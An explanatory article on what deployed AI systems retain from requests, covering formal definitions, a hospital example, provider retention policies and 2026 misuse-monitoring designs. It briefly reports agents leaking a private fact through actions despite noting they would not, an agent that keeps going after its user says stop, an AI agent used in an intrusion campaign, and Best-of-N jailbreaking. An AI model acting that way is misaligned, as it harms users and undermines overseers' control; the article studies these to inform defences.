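# Limiting and verifying what the parts of an AI system can retain

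## What it means for an AI system to retain something

An AI system retains information about a request if any of its parts keeps that information after the system has answered. A question typed into a chatbot passes through several programs on its way to the model and back, and any of them can keep a copy, a summary or some smaller trace. Hospitals, banks and law firms that buy these systems often want to limit what the systems keep. To set a limit, or to judge whether a provider has followed it, they need a precise definition of retention. Computer scientists have worked on such a definition since the early 1970s.

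### The parts of a deployed system

A component is a separately bounded part of an AI system. A typical deployment of a large language model has most of these:

- The gateway receives requests from the network, checks who sent them and passes them on.
- The model server runs the model on the provider's processors.
- The weights are the billions of numbers that training produced. They stay the same from one request to the next unless somebody trains the model further.
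- The context is the text in front of the model while it answers: instructions, the question, any attached documents. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- The KV cache holds the key and value vectors that a transformer, the usual design of language model, computes for each token. The server keeps them so that it need not compute them again.
- Agent memory consists of notes, files or database records that an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps) writes in one session and reads in a later one.
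- Tools are outside programs that the model can call, such as a calendar or a patient database.
- Logs are the running records that nearly all of these programs write about their own work.

Some of what a component holds disappears in normal use. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the context window as volatile working memory that vanishes when the call ends. A component's persistent state is anything that remains in it after a request and could affect its later behaviour or be read later. The survey defines this category broadly enough to include a calendar reminder and a deletion request that has reached only some of the copies, though few people would call either a memory.

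Suppose a hospital's staff use an assistant built on a language model. It handles 2,000 requests a day, each of 10,000 tokens, or about 40 KB of text. It also carries follow-up reminders from one visit to the next, so it has to retain some information. The requests add up to 80 MB a day, or about 29 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Because storage costs will never force anyone to delete the conversations, someone has to decide to do it.

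### Why limit retention, and why keep records

The plainest reason not to keep the requests is confidentiality, since they contain diagnoses. A thief who breaks into a server can take only what is on it, and a court can order a company to hand over only the records it has. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) points out that customers can see from wrong outputs that a computing service is doing its job badly, but generally have no sign that it is leaking their data. A hospital that waits for evidence of a leak before asking for limits may therefore never ask for them.

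Another reason is that agents can carry information between tasks that they should not connect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group. It learns one scientist's preferred methods in crystallography and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals an unpublished research direction, even though nobody has attacked the system.

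A system can also leak information that no single session contained. One conversation might mention that the patient in bed 12 is a local councillor, and another that the patient in bed 12 is on a particular drug. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 288 synthetic cases of this kind, in which the agent had an ordinary task that did not require the sensitive link. It found that checking which individual facts reached the agent was not enough to test privacy, and that how the remembered facts connected mattered more.

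There are nevertheless good reasons to keep records. Some misuse shows only in a pattern across many requests, and engineers can rarely fix a fault without seeing what triggered it. A hospital may also have to explain, months later, why its assistant told a ward to move an appointment. Ding and colleagues call the general duty temporal accountability, meaning that a system with consequential memory should be able to record what information it had, when it had it, and why it acted.

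The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, required computers in its class C2 to meet both aims. They had to keep one user's leftover data from the next user and maintain a protected audit trail. Each audit entry had to record the time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded, along with the name of any file opened or deleted. It did not have to include the file's contents. AI providers have a harder time separating the two aims, because the evidence of misuse is usually in the text itself.

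### A definition

Imagine the same day twice. In one version a patient tells the assistant about a drinking problem in session A, and in the other the patient mentions hay fever. Afterwards a second user sends the assistant an identical request in both versions. If nothing the component then does, and nothing anyone could read out of it, is any likelier in one version than in the other, then the component has kept nothing that separates them. In general terms:

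*A component retains nothing of session A if, for the same later input, its later behaviour and its readable contents have the same distribution whatever was said in A.*

With Y for the later behaviour, S for the readable contents and b for the later input, the condition is that

Pr(Y, S | A = a, b) = Pr(Y, S | A = a′, b)

for every pair of possible conversations a and a′ and every b.

The definition uses distributions because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't by themselves prove that the system retained anything. The definition includes readable contents because a log that the model never reads doesn't affect its answers, but an administrator or a thief can still open it.

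Behaviour has to include actions as well as words. *AgentTell* (2026) studied browser-using agents that learned a private fact and then moved to another website. In 1,383 of 7,630 such sessions, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share the fact, but in 784 of those its actions revealed it anyway. One agent, running on Claude, noted that it was moving on without sharing the user's subscription plan, then opened the help guide for the Plus plan. Another, running on Gemini, chose general help because opening the Plus guide would have disclosed the plan. Even that choice would count as retention under the definition if an agent that had never learned the plan would have chosen differently.

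The phrase "whatever was said" deliberately loosens the test. A request counter passes, since it shows the same number whether the patient talked about drinking or hay fever. A token counter fails because the two conversations differ in length.

### Noninterference and cleared memory

Lampson had a similar idea in 1973. He wanted to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else, and he first observed that such a program "must be memoryless", meaning that it must not preserve information within itself from one call to the next.

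Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the exact version, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. They modelled the computer as a state machine and compared two runs, one with an arbitrary sequence of commands and one with the first group's commands removed from that sequence. Every user in the second group must see the same output in both. For the case of complete isolation, Rushby (1982) put it more plainly in *Proof of Separability*, saying that each user of a shared machine should see behaviour indistinguishable from that of a private machine.

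The definition of retention above is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference with two changes. It requires equal output distributions rather than equal outputs, because their machine is deterministic and a language model is not. It also doesn't require hiding the fact that a session took place, which their definition does by deleting the first group's commands.

A property of all possible command sequences sounds impossible to check, since there are infinitely many. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out the way round this, a version of an earlier theorem by Goguen and Meseguer. For each user, sort the machine's states into groups that look alike to that user. Then prove three facts about single steps:

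1. States that look alike to a user give that user the same outputs.
2. The same action, taken in two states that look alike, leads to two states that still look alike.
3. An action by somebody who must not interfere with the user leaves the state looking as it did.

Induction on the length of the sequence does the rest. This is why a proof can cover inputs that no tester ever tried.

The hospital's assistant fails the strict property by design, because it must remember reminders. The hospital wants information to pass from one visit to the next only through the reminder store. Rushby's 1992 report covers this kind of rule, which he calls channel control. His example is an encryption device in which messages may cross from the private side to the public side only through the encryption unit, except for the address headers, which may use a bypass. He notes that specifying what the units on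 the permitted route must do is a separate problem. Goguen and Meseguer's approach also doesn't address a problem that matters for agents, which is that somebody can infer a secret by combining information they were allowed to have, as in the case of the councillor in bed 12.

Practical security standards approached retention through hardware. When memory or disk space passes from one program to the next, the earlier program's data may still be there. The Department of Defense called its remedy object reuse. It requires that no information from an earlier user's actions, "including encrypted representations of information", be available to whoever receives the storage next. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, has the same rule under the name residual information protection. A product can apply it to a listed set of objects or to all of them,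 and can make the old contents unavailable either when a program gives up the storage or when the next one receives it. With the second option, old data can remain in unused memory until the space is reassigned. STIG Viewer (2023), a website that republishes US defence security requirements, gives both names for the control and applies it to registers, main memory and hard disks.

Clearing storage before reuse is necessary for forgetting but far from sufficient, because the rule applies only when storage is reassigned. A provider can comply with it and still keep a log file indefinitely by never releasing the storage that holds it.

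### How much can pass through k bits

Where some retention is unavoidable, its size still sets a limit. Choose a moment in time. Let X be everything said before it, M the persistent state at that moment, B the later input and Y the later outputs. Storage of k bits can represent 2^k distinct states, the starting point of the capacity argument in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026). If there is no other path from past to future, two histories that leave the same M behind must produce the same distribution of outputs for the same B. The outputs can therefore sort all possible histories into at most 2^k groups. In the notation of information theory,

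I(X; Y | B) ≤ I(X; M | B) ≤ H(M) ≤ k.

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. The first inequality holds because processing M cannot add information about X. So at most k bits about the past reach the later outputs, however capable the model is.

Two recent papers derive minimum failure rates from the bound. The inequality in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) implies that a 1,000-bit memory used to recall 2,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, will be wrong on at least 11% of them on average. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) proves a similar limit for reproducing whole blocks of random data. Under that limit, a system with 1 KB of memory can reproduce 2,000 random 128-bit numbers with a success rate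 of at most about 4%.

The same paper also shows how easily the bound stops applying. Its method keeps short handles in the prompt and the full blocks elsewhere, and recovers any block byte for byte once it knows which one to fetch, so the prompt is small but nothing has been lost. This is why the bound requires that there be no other path. *Dude, Where's My State?* states that every file, database or log that the component can reach counts towards k. File names, timestamps and the mere existence of a record also count, since each of them can differ from one history to another.

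The later input must not repeat earlier information. If a nurse pastes last week's discharge letter into today's request, the answer may quote the letter in full even though the assistant retained nothing. In that case, the bound covers only what the output adds to what B already revealed. Random numbers used in the later session must also be fresh, or they act as another store. The bound applies to a single moment, so a store that the assistant rewrites at every visit can pass on up to k new bits each time.

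Suppose each patient's reminder at the hospital is a 13-bit code: nine bits for a date within the next 512 days and four for one of 16 kinds of follow-up, one of which means "none". Two thousand reminders take 26,000 bits, a little over 3 KB, compared with 80 MB of conversation. The assistant could abuse the code, for instance by using odd dates to mark patients who drink, but each reminder could still carry at most 13 bits. Lampson made the same point about the bill that a computing service sends its owner, which can leak only a few bits or tens of bits if its format is suitably restricted.

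Even one retained bit can be harmful, since it can reveal whether a patient has HIV. Smith criticised average measures of leakage on related grounds in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), because they can look reassuring while a secret remains easy to guess. He proposed measuring the chance that an adversary guesses the secret in one try. A limit on the number of bits still gives a bound under this measure, because k bits can multiply that chance by at most 2^k. But when a secret has two equally likely values, a single bit can raise the chance from one half to certainty.

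### Inspect, constrain or trust

For any component, a claim about retention can rest on three kinds of support, and a hotel has an everyday example of each.

Some kinds of retention *can be inspected*. A hotel guest can open the room safe to see whether the last occupant left something in it, and the hospital can read its reminder store. Inspection covers only the places somebody thought to open, at the time they opened them. The reader may also miss the meaning of what is there, for example by seeing a list of dates and not noticing that the odd ones mean something.

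Retention is *formally constrained* when a proof or a mechanism limits it for every input, including those that nobody tested. The counter at the hotel's car park has three digits, so it can show only one of 1,000 values, which is slightly under 10 bits and too little to hold a guest list. A program that rejects any reminder outside the 13-bit format would impose such a limit for the hospital, provided the assistant has no other place to write. *PerMIT* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about the integrity of agent memory, meaning its protection against improper changes. The proofs treat the language model as an arbitrary strategy for choosing its next operation, so they don't assume that the model behaves well. They do assume that the running software matches the mathematical description, which Goguen and Meseguer warned in 1982 must be verified separately.

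A hotel clerk photocopies a guest's passport and promises to shred the copy at checkout. The guest can't check whether this happens, so the promise *must be trusted*. Most of what a hospital knows about its supplier's logs and backups rests on promises like this. The supplier may be honest, and the contract may be sound and carry penalties for a breach, but the hospital still can't see what the supplier has kept. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes trusted execution environments as isolated areas that protect data even when the operating system around them is compromised. These environments can replace part of such a promise with a check on which software is running.

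## Listing every place where a request can leave a trace

A hospital can judge its supplier's promises about retention only if it knows which data stores they cover, so it first needs a list of those stores. The simplest way to make one is to follow a single request and note every place that could record it. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to summarise a patient's discharge letter and set a follow-up reminder.

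### The route of one request

The nurse's browser can keep the text in its history or in a saved draft. The hospital's gateway then adds the assistant's instructions and sends everything to the model provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. Gateways usually log a line for each request. A setting determines whether that line includes the letter, and an engineer who turned on full logging to diagnose a fault may have forgotten to turn it off.

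At the provider, a load balancer passes the request to a machine with spare capacity and typically records the time, the sender and the size. The system that decrypts the traffic has access to the text, and the provider doesn't always run that system itself. OpenAI, for example, uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests within the region when customers send them to its American or European addresses. Safety classifiers, which are models that detect misuse, check the incoming request and the outgoing answer. The provider may keep their scores, the text or both.

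The model server holds the text in ordinary (host) memory and the KV cache in the memory of the accelerator, the specialised processor that runs the model. Either can remain after the answer is sent. Some servers, for example, keep the cache for later requests and move it to a solid-state disk when memory fills up. If the server program crashes, the operating system may save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to examine, and that copy contains any letters the program was working on. Engineers also record traces, step-by-step histories of a request that often include each step's input and output.

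Other copies come from features the hospital chose to use. A provider's conversation feature keeps earlier messages so the hospital's software doesn't have to resend them. If the nurse uploaded the letter as a file, the file stays on the provider's servers. It may also go into a vector store, a database that represents passages as lists of numbers so the assistant can search them by meaning. A call to an appointment system leaves an entry in that system. The billing system counts the tokens, and backups copy much of what is on disk.

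The table gives the default lifetimes, before the hospital negotiates anything. OpenAI's figures come from its guide to API data controls, as of 6 November 2026. Anthropic's come from its undated *How long do you store my organization's data?* and its *API and data retention*, as of 10 November. Google's figures are for its cloud platform for businesses and come from its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 29 November, and its abuse-monitoring page, as of 23 November.

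| Place | What it stores | Who writes it | Default lifetime | Who can read it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client (browser or app) | Text | Hospital's software | Until someone clears it | Anyone with access to the device | Inspect |
| Hospital gateway | Metadata; text if full logging is on | Hospital | Hospital's choice | Hospital's administrators | Inspect |
| Load balancer | Metadata | Provider or its subcontractor | No figure given | Their engineers | Trust |
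| Input and output classifiers, with their abuse logs | Text and scores | Provider | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Anthropic: up to 30 days; if flagged, 2 years for text and 7 for scores. Google: up to 90 days for flagged prompts | Authorised staff | Trust |
| Accelerator and host memory | Text and vectors | Model server | Until overwritten; Google caches for up to 24 hours | Provider's administrators | Trust |
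| Solid-state disk | Vectors | Model server | Up to 24 hours at OpenAI and Google | Provider's administrators | Trust |
| Crash dumps | Whatever was in memory | Operating system | No figure given | Provider's engineers | Trust |
| Debugging traces | Text and metadata | Hospital or provider | Depends on the tracing service | Anyone with an account on it | Inspect the hospital's own; trust the provider's |
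| Conversation state | Text | Provider | OpenAI: 30 days or until deletion, by endpoint | Hospital and provider | Inspect what the API lists; trust the rest |
| Uploaded files and vector stores | Text and vectors | Provider, at the hospital's request | Until deletion or a set expiry date | Hospital and provider | Inspect what the API lists; trust the rest |
| Reminder store | 13-bit codes | Assistant | Hospital's choice | Hospital | Constrain |
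| Outside tools | Text of each call | Tool's operator | Operator's policy | Operator | Trust, unless the hospital runs the tool |
| Billing records | Metadata | Provider | No figure given | Provider; hospital sees the totals | Trust |
| Backups | Copies of other stores | Whoever runs each store | No figure given | Their administrators | Inspect the hospital's own; trust the provider's |

Only the reminder store qualifies as "constrain", and only if a program rejects anything outside the 13-bit format. Customers can check some of the provider's settings. Google lets a customer query whether the customer's project caches data on disk, in memory or not at all, and displays a banner when ZDR is active for OpenAI's models on its platform. The hospital can use these checks to see which setting applies, but it can't inspect the disks. The providers' data-control pages don't list how long crash dumps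 or backups are kept, so the hospital has to ask about both before it signs.

### What zero data retention changes

OpenAI divides the data it stores into abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The logs can hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs, and are kept for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data a feature keeps in order to work. Customers who want less data retained can request one of two controls, both of which need OpenAI's approval.

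Modified Abuse Monitoring takes the customer's content out of the abuse logs. ZDR does the same, and also changes how two endpoints (API addresses that each accept one kind of request) handle the "store" setting. On the Responses and Chat Completions endpoints, which generate answers, OpenAI treats "store" as false even when the customer's software sets it to true.

This matters because the Responses endpoint stores its data for at least 30 days by default. The default is easy to miss because the summary table in OpenAI's guide lists that endpoint's application state as "None", and the 30 days appear in a note further down. A hospital that chose Modified Abuse Monitoring but didn't change the setting would have no letters in the abuse logs, but about 60,000 requests in application state at any time.

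Many features fall outside ZDR altogether. In November 2026 they included:

- At OpenAI, stored conversations, threads, agents, files, vector stores, batches (large jobs that run in the background), fine-tuning and evaluations. These keep application state until the customer deletes it. For threads and vector stores, OpenAI's servers then take another 30 days to delete the data.
- At Anthropic, batches (29 days), code execution (up to 30 days), uploaded files, the connector to outside tool servers, and managed agents, whose transcripts last until the customer deletes them.
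- At Google, answers that draw on Google Search, for which it keeps queries and context for up to three days, and on Google Maps, for which it keeps prompts and outputs for 30. Its Deep Research agent stores sessions for seven days unless the customer deletes them sooner.

Anthropic's API still lets an engineer call such features from an account that has ZDR, and Anthropic treats each use as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. The hospital could enforce the limit itself by having its gateway reject any request whose endpoint or settings aren't on an approved list, though this would constrain only what the hospital sends.

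American hospitals have another option, which is easy to confuse with ZDR. Anthropic offers API access designed for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. It recommends this access to organisations that handle patient data and says they don't also need ZDR. With this option, the API does reject most ineligible features with an error message. But Anthropic can retain data under safeguards such as encryption and access controls, so a hospital that wants its letters deleted once the assistant has answered should ask for that separately.

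The providers also have different rules for caches. Anthropic's definition of ZDR rules out storage "at rest", meaning on disk or similar media, and Anthropic keeps prompt caches only in memory. OpenAI may write encrypted caches to storage on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours, yet lists the endpoints that do so as eligible for ZDR. Google's "durable caching" also writes to storage for up to 24 hours. It is on by default for supported Gemini models, and Google tells customers whose policies forbid storage at rest to turn it off.

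### The exceptions that remain

Even with ZDR on and every feature eligible, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags so that a person can review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to report apparent cases. The classifier could mistakenly flag a clinical photograph from a children's ward, and OpenAI would then keep the photograph for review.

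Anthropic may also keep text despite a ZDR agreement. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. It may also keep data when the law requires it, for instance under a legal hold, an obligation to preserve records that may matter in a dispute. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers.

The choice of model can also remove ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Google keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use other companies' models that it classes as "Advanced AI", unless the model's maker approves an exemption. The contract terms in Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed up to 60 days as of June 2026. A hospital should plan for the figure in the contract, since Google has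 the right to keep the logs that long. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models if it gives advance written notice.

Finally, no provider's ZDR covers third parties. Many assistants reach outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. OpenAI states that data sent to such a server falls under that server's own retention policy. Even fetching a web page can leave a trace, because the site's publisher may record the page's address, which can contain the name of a drug or disease.

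### Three promises that sound alike

A company can store customers' data without training on it, so a salesperson who is asked about storage and replies that the company never trains on the data hasn't answered the question. OpenAI says it hasn't used API data for training since March 2023 unless customers opted in, but it still keeps abuse logs by default. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, made the same point in August 2026 when it compared the three providers' policies. Not training on data, not storing it and not letting staff read it are separate promises, and each can hold when another doesn't.

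The promise not to store is the most useful of the three, since nobody can later read or train on a letter that no longer exists. It doesn't fully replace the promise not to train, because a provider could in principle train on the text before deleting it, leaving traces in the weights.

A provider can promise that its staff won't read customers' data and still store all of it. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days from a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model with looser limits on cybersecurity work. For customers with a negotiated master agreement, it says these logs "adhere to ZDR standards" because they stay inside the customer's environment and the terms give Google no right to human review. This is still retention under the definition in the previous section, since a thief or a court could obtain the text. OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Private Retention, which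 it treats as separate from ZDR. It keeps content in encrypted logs that its staff don't review unless the law requires it.

Customers can also waive the promise not to train on their data in exchange for a discount. Google's *Data logging and sharing*, as of 1 November 2026, describes a "Contributor Tier" that takes up to 50% off the price of some models. In return, Google may use the data to improve its products and its machine learning. Google warns customers not to submit sensitive information under the scheme. The tier applies to a whole project, so one developer at the hospital could waive the promise for every patient whose data passes through it.

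The hospital has to trust that all three promises are kept. An outside audit can strengthen that trust, but the hospital then relies on what the auditor saw. OpenAI reports that it has completed an audit under SOC 2, a standard for examining a service company's controls.

### How inventories go wrong

People often forget to list trace stores that were set up for a temporary purpose. Suppose the hospital's engineers connect a monitoring service to find out why reminders are slow. They fix the fault, but the service keeps receiving discharge letters. Anthropic can export traces to a service the customer chooses, and notes that this service's own retention and access rules apply once the data arrives. The hospital could therefore have a faultless ZDR agreement and still be sending its letters to a monitoring company that isn't on the list.

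An inventory can also go out of date without anyone at the hospital changing anything. In August 2026 Business Standard described the default caching on Google's business platform as in-memory, but by 29 November Google's own page listed durable caching as a default too. Google's separate service for developers now records ordinary calls to the model by default for projects created from 26 October 2026, and keeps the logs for up to 55 days. Logs copied into a dataset have no set limit. Two of the hospital's projects could therefore run identical code and retain different things, depending on when they were created.

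The hospital also needs separate lines for Google's developer and business products, because their retention periods differ. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, last updated in May 2026, gives 30 days for data from answers that use Google Search, compared with three days on the business platform. For abuse monitoring, Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the developer service, while the business platform keeps flagged prompts for up to 90 days. Each line of an inventory needs the exact product name and the date somebody last checked it.

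A list that covers only the text also misses metadata that reveals it. A developer can give the model a schema, a template that limits which fields its answer may contain and what values they may take. Anthropic caches these schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, even under ZDR, and doesn't give them the protection that patient data in messages receives. If a developer takes the permitted values from the ward's patient list, so that the model can name only real patients, the cache holds that list. Anthropic warns customers against doing this. OpenAI promises to store content in a chosen region, but the promise doesn't cover schemas, which it classes as "system data" along with billing and usage data.

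Billing records can also reveal information about a request. If the assistant uses a much longer set of instructions for the HIV clinic than for other departments, the token count on the bill may be enough to show where a request came from. A classifier score can reveal even more. Someone who sees a high self-harm score next to a user's name learns most of what the message was about.

The most damaging place to leave off the list is a gateway that keeps what the model provider deletes. 302.ai, run by a Hong Kong company, gives customers access to many companies' models through one service. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the site's researchers found one of 302.ai's storage areas on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public. It held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 TB. Most were images, video and audio, but more than 144,000 were chat logs with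 prompts, replies and timestamps, and some of the logs included home addresses and birth dates.

The cause was a public-access setting, which Cybernews thinks was very probably a mistake. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the store had no password or encryption. The researchers found it in early August 2026 and saw it closed a month later. Nobody outside the company knows how long it had been open before the researchers found it. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied the files, but says others could have found them the way its team did. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai.

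A larger exposure earlier in 2026 had a similar cause. Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and stores the conversations itself. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports that a researcher reached about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users through a misconfigured database. A ZDR agreement with the model companies would not have protected any of those messages, because they leaked from the app's own copies.

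## Deciding what must be kept, for how long and by whom

302.ai and Chat & Ask AI leaked conversations because they had stored them. Storing nothing would be the simplest protection, but in 2026 the leading model providers argued that they need a history of past requests to catch their most dangerous users. Many customers replied that they couldn't let a provider hold that history, so the providers designed systems that store it with the customer. A hospital that had asked its supplier not to create a log may therefore have to protect one itself, and eventually delete it, if it uses the newest models.

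### Misuse that shows only across many requests

A classifier that checks one request at a time is weak against an attacker who keeps trying. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A monitor that sees the attempts together can stop the account after the first few dozen. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites this technique, state espionage and data extortion as reasons for storing prompts.

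Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that a thief with a company's access key sends requests that look ordinary one at a time and stand out only against the company's normal traffic. If someone stole the hospital's key, the first sign might be a stream of harmless programming questions from an account that had only summarised discharge letters.

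An intruder can also divide an attack into steps that each seem innocent. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, documented by Anthropic, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An AI agent can also be at fault without an intruder directing it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. A monitor can recognise this only if it still has the instruction.

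These cases show that a monitor has to keep some information, though not necessarily the full text. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something over time. Under the earlier definition of retention, a monitor whose alerts depend on last week's requests has retained information about them.

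A monitor may need to retain very little to detect repeated attempts at a refused request. A nine-bit counter of each user's refused requests can count to 511, which is enough to catch 300 variations of a request from one account. If an attacker spreads them over 100 accounts, the counter misses the attack because each account shows only about three refusals. To connect the accounts, the monitor needs something they share, such as a network address or the wording of the prompts.

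The providers have given less support for any particular retention period. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security noted that the company doesn't claim the period has to be 30 days. Whatever fixed period is chosen, a patient attacker can leave longer gaps between steps, though this slows the attack.

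### Customers who can't let a provider hold their data

Regulated companies told Anthropic that each new "trusted data vendor" requires them to notify all of their own customers and update contracts. They also have internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data, and many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They already employ people with the training and clearance to read such documents, so they objected less to human review than to having a supplier's staff do it.

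The hospital's 2,000 requests a day add up to 60,000 records over 30 days, or about 2.4 GB of text. If the hospital had told patients that no AI supplier keeps their letters, it would have to withdraw that statement before using a model with a 30-day retention rule.

Some organisations declined to use models under a rule that their prompts be stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, wouldn't run its verified tests on one of Anthropic's models under such a rule, because the stored prompts would have included the puzzles.

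### How the 30-day record moved to the customer

Under Anthropic's rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026, the company would keep prompts and outputs from its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days on every platform, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). This was its most capable family of models and included Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that using these models would void a ZDR agreement for that traffic and that they couldn't opt out. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's assurance that it wouldn't train new models on the data.

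A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers could read a conversation if the company's systems flagged it for potential serious harm, or if the customer asked in writing. Their software prevented them from copying or exporting it. Each access went into a log that, according to Anthropic, reviewers couldn't suppress or modify, and eligible customers could add access logs of their own. A hospital with such a log can inspect the entries, but it still has to trust that nobody can reach the data by a route the log doesn't cover.

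In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic had already decided not to impose a similar rule on the latest version of its Opus model.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Under zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI also planned an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys the customer holds. In both versions, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. It can use these to decide whether to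 act against the customer, who can appeal and may share the text as evidence. The Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to September.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Until EFS was ready, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For about twelve weeks, those customers could use the models without the records that Anthropic had called necessary for effective detection. Anthropic may have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models, but someone could still misuse them with credentials stolen from a reputable company. The concession suggests that Anthropic considered the records valuable but thought it could temporarily do without them when the commercial cost of requiring them was high.

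An early version of EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. The customer supplies storage in its own cloud account, and the system transfers inputs and outputs there and deletes the temporary copies. Monitoring software then scans the stored data and creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team if it finds a suspicious pattern. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a case includes the category of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The case doesn't include the prompts or responses.

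The three arrangements compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer; OpenAI in a planned option | Customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer |
| How long | 30 days, longer for flagged content | No figure given | 30 days |
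| What scans it | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud |
| How often | No figure given | No figure given | "Occasional 15-minute scans" |
| What reaches the provider | The text, with human access to flagged conversations | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer investigates; OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer's security team, which reports back |
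| Verdict | Trust | Inspect the customer's own storage; trust the scanner | Inspect the storage; trust the scanner |

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests through the Messages API, the main interface for questions and answers. EFS doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or managed agents, which are also outside ZDR. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

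### What the designs leave unexplained

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz attributes the phrase "occasional 15-minute scans" to Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models. It might mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or that each examines 15 minutes of traffic. A scan limited to 15 minutes of traffic would miss an attack that unfolds over a week, unless the software kept notes from earlier scans, which would be another store of data. In September Anthropic described a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length.

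Reports also differ on what the customer's own staff can read. Abdullahi describes the security team reviewing flagged transcripts. According to Exame, the documentation describes records that may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, encrypted in a form that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both reports could be right if the team uses the identifiers to find the same conversations in its own systems. But the hospital would then have to keep a second, readable copy of every conversation, which would give a thief another copy to look for. The hospital should ask about this before enabling EFS.

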